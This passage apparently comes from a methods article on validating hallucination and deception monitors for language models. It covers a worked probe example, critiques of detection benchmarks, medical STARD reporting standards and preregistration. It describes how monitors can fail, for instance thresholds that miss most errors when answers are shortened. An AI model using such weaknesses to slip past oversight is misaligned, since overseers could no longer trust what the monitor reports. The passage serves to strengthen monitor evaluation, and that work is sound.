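Suppose a team builds a probe that scores every token and uses the maximum as the response's score. The team claims that this monitor can pick the correct answer from several responses to the same question. To test this, they collect ten responses to each of 200 questions and have a judge model label them. People relabel 150 responses from each length range. The team set the threshold beforehand, on separate data, to flag 5% of correct responses.

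| Response length | Right | Wrong | Labels that people agree with | Right responses flagged | Wrong responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | 700 | 100 | 96% | 1% | 8% |
| 100 to 399 tokens | 500 | 200 | 94% | 5% | 23% |
| 400 tokens or more | 200 | 300 | 82% | 19% | 42% |
| All | 1,400 | 600 | 92% | 5% | 30% |

The second table gives the AUROCs, with intervals from resampling whole questions. The length-only baseline uses just the three length ranges above.

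| Test | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, same question (primary test) | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| Monitor, all responses | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Length-only baseline | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Question-only baseline | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Monitor, same length range | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Monitor, new responses after a request for brief answers | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

The team could summarise these results as follows:

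> The monitor failed its primary test. Before testing, the developers set a minimum within-question AUROC of 0.60, and the result was 0.52 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.56). The AUROC over all responses was 0.80, but a classifier given only the question reached 0.79. The monitor flagged 5% of correct responses overall and 19% of those with 400 tokens or more. When the developers asked for answers of under 100 tokens and kept the same threshold, the monitor caught 8% of wrong responses, down from 30%. People disagreed with 18% of the labels for the longest responses, so the error rates for that group are uncertain. The developers do not recommend using the monitor to choose among answers.

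If the report had given only the AUROC of 0.80 and the false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor would have looked successful. The monitor mostly recognises hard questions, but only the question-only baseline and the within-question test show this. The length checks would have missed it, because the monitor beats the length-only baseline and still works within each length range.

When the model is asked for brief answers, the AUROC falls only from 0.80 to 0.74, but the threshold is too high for short responses, whose maximum scores tend to be lower. An operator who saw only the AUROC would not know that the monitor now misses most of the errors it used to catch.

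### What current benchmarks require

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. Its main strength is that every method gets the same responses, labels and data splits. Methods that need activations get the mean activation over the answer's tokens by default. This simplifies comparison, but it may disadvantage methods whose signal comes from only a few tokens.

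GPT-4o-mini labels each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the benchmark excludes abstentions from the AUROC. Li and colleagues caution that these labels are not human-certified. They publish confidence intervals for selected results.

None of the 16 methods is a length-only or question-only baseline. A length-only baseline would be easy to add, because the software already saves the number of tokens in each response. It also saves five extra sampled responses per question, with their sequence probabilities, but labels only the main response. Labelling the extra responses would let researchers test sequence probability within questions. To test a probe the same way, they would also have to save the activations for those responses, which the software can optionally do.

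A more serious weakness is that the benchmark uses the test data to choose the direction of each score. If high scores go with right answers, it reverses the score, so a detector that ranks answers backwards appears to work. The operator of a real monitor has to choose the direction before knowing which answers are right.

Choosing whichever direction gives the higher AUROC also inflates results on small datasets. One test set of programming problems has only 33 responses. If about a third of them belong to one class, a useless score would average an AUROC of about 0.59 under this choice. For one model, the interval for perplexity's AUROC on this test set runs from 0.30 to 0.77.

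Li and colleagues say that the benchmark does not certify detectors for high-stakes use, so it would be unfair to criticize it for failing as a deployment standard. The risk is that others will use its rankings as a deployment standard anyway.

*HALT* (2026) reports more of the length information on the list. Its benchmark, HUB, includes the quartiles and maximum of response length for each group of tasks, separately for training, validation and test data. Readers also need these distributions separately for right and wrong responses to judge whether length could explain a detector's performance.

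### What medicine already requires

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long faced similar problems. In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) list 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. They warn that a test's error rates depend on which patients take it and what tests those patients have already had. A study that uses only healthy people as the comparison group may therefore give a misleading estimate of how the test will perform in a clinic. Setting a deception probe's threshold on unrelated chat carries the same risk.

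Many of the items have a direct counterpart for monitors.

| STARD 2015 item | Counterpart for a monitor |
|---|---|
| Intended use and clinical role of the test | The claim |
| The reference standard and the reason for choosing it | The correctness label |
| Whether the assessors of the reference standard knew the test result | Whether the judge model also helped compute the score |
| Cut-offs, and whether they were fixed in advance | The deployed threshold |
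| How the study handled indeterminate results | How the study counted refusals |
| Severity of disease in patients who have it, and other diagnoses in those who do not | Length and difficulty of wrong and right responses |
| Test results tabulated against the reference standard | Right and wrong responses flagged |
| Registration and full protocol | A primary test fixed in advance |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to medical AI. It has 18 new or modified items, and more than 240 people helped develop it. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should say whether the condition is distributed in their data as they would expect among the intended patients, and how any external test data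 differ from the training data.

Both requirements would apply if researchers validated a monitor on 50-token answers and an operator then used it on 2,000-token answers. Neither STARD list includes text length or question difficulty, so a version for language-model monitors would have to add them. The lists also set no minimum performance, so a study can report every item even if the test is useless.

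Guidelines alone do not guarantee good reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five cited adherence to STARD in their methods. Bossuyt and colleagues write that the average number of items reported rose by only 1.4 after the original 2003 version.

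Publishing the data behind the results may therefore do more good than a checklist. Most of the reanalyses require only one row per response, containing the question's identifier, the response's length, score and label, and whether the model refused. Including the token-level signals would also let others try different pooling rules. Movahhedrad and colleagues were able to study reversed rankings without running a model because another team had released the answers and uncertainty scores.

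### Fixing the analysis in advance

Running more analyses gives researchers more chances to find a favorable result by luck. If they run ten independent tests on a worthless monitor, each with a 5% chance of a false success, it will pass at least one about 40% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose one primary test, and the minimum result that counts as success, before they see any results. They should also fix in advance the score's direction, the pooling rule, the threshold, the length ranges and the treatment of refusals. The other analyses can help explain the primary result but cannot replace it.

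A preregistered test is useful only if it can fail. Mittal and Mittal tested a low-compute baseline that measures word overlap between sampled answers. They preregistered the prediction that, for at least half of the models, its AUROC would fall within the 95% interval of at least one of two more complex methods. The prediction held for both models.

However, the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, so the intervals were very wide. For one model, the interval for semantic entropy ran from 0.50 to 0.86. Less data would have widened the intervals and made the prediction even easier to confirm. A stricter test would state the largest difference that still counts as a tie, such as 0.03, and require the whole interval for the difference to fall within that limit in either direction.

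The same small samples weaken their finding that the ranking of detectors reverses between the two models. The rank correlation was −0.80, but two random rankings of four detectors correlate at −0.80 or lower one time in six.

Researchers who reanalyse old data cannot preregister in the usual sense, but they can still limit their choices. Movahhedrad and colleagues fixed the pairs of methods, the labels, the score directions and the data split before computing any comparisons. They call this a retrospective protocol and label a later analysis post hoc. Their procedure also allows the answer "unresolved" when the evidence neither confirms a ranking nor shows a reversal. Validation reports need this option too, because a wide interval around 0.5 does not prove that a monitor is useless.

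A report that needs several primary comparisons should use a stricter significance threshold. Qiao and colleagues used the Holm correction, a standard way to do this, for 32 comparisons between their two-word score and each simpler rule. The two-word score beat perplexity in 30 comparisons, and 26 of those remained significant after the correction. It beat the one-word score in only 12, of which 3 remained significant.

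### Useful monitors and small teams

Strict length controls could lead an operator to reject a monitor that is useful because it uses length, so the tests a monitor must pass should depend on the claim made about it. If the claim is only that flagged outputs are more likely to contain errors, a poor result among responses of similar length should not disqualify the monitor, but the report should still include it.

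For such a monitor, the tests on other kinds of output matter most. In *HalluCXR*, length predicted hallucinations well overall but had an AUROC of only 0.45 on narrowly targeted questions, whose answers were all short. A hospital that used length to decide which X-ray interpretations a doctor should check first would lose all the benefit if it switched to such questions.

Seven of the ten items need no new responses or labels, and neither does the comparison within length ranges. Small teams can reasonably object to the cost of the rest. Mittal and Mittal ran their whole study in about six hours on one modest graphics processor.

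Precision is harder to get without many labelled responses. Even if a monitor flags none of 300 right responses in a length range, its true false-alarm rate there could be about 1%. A team that wants to verify a 1% rate in several ranges therefore needs well over a thousand right responses. Benchmark developers could do some of this work for everyone by releasing several labelled responses per question, with human labels for a sample at each length. The released responses would help most with signals computed from the models that produced them, since a probe for a new model needs responses from that model.

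A small team with only one response per question can also limit its claim to saying that its score helps find questions the model is likely to get wrong, and leave open whether the score helps choose between answers. A company that relies on a monitor to catch lies or misuse has much less excuse for skipping the more demanding tests.
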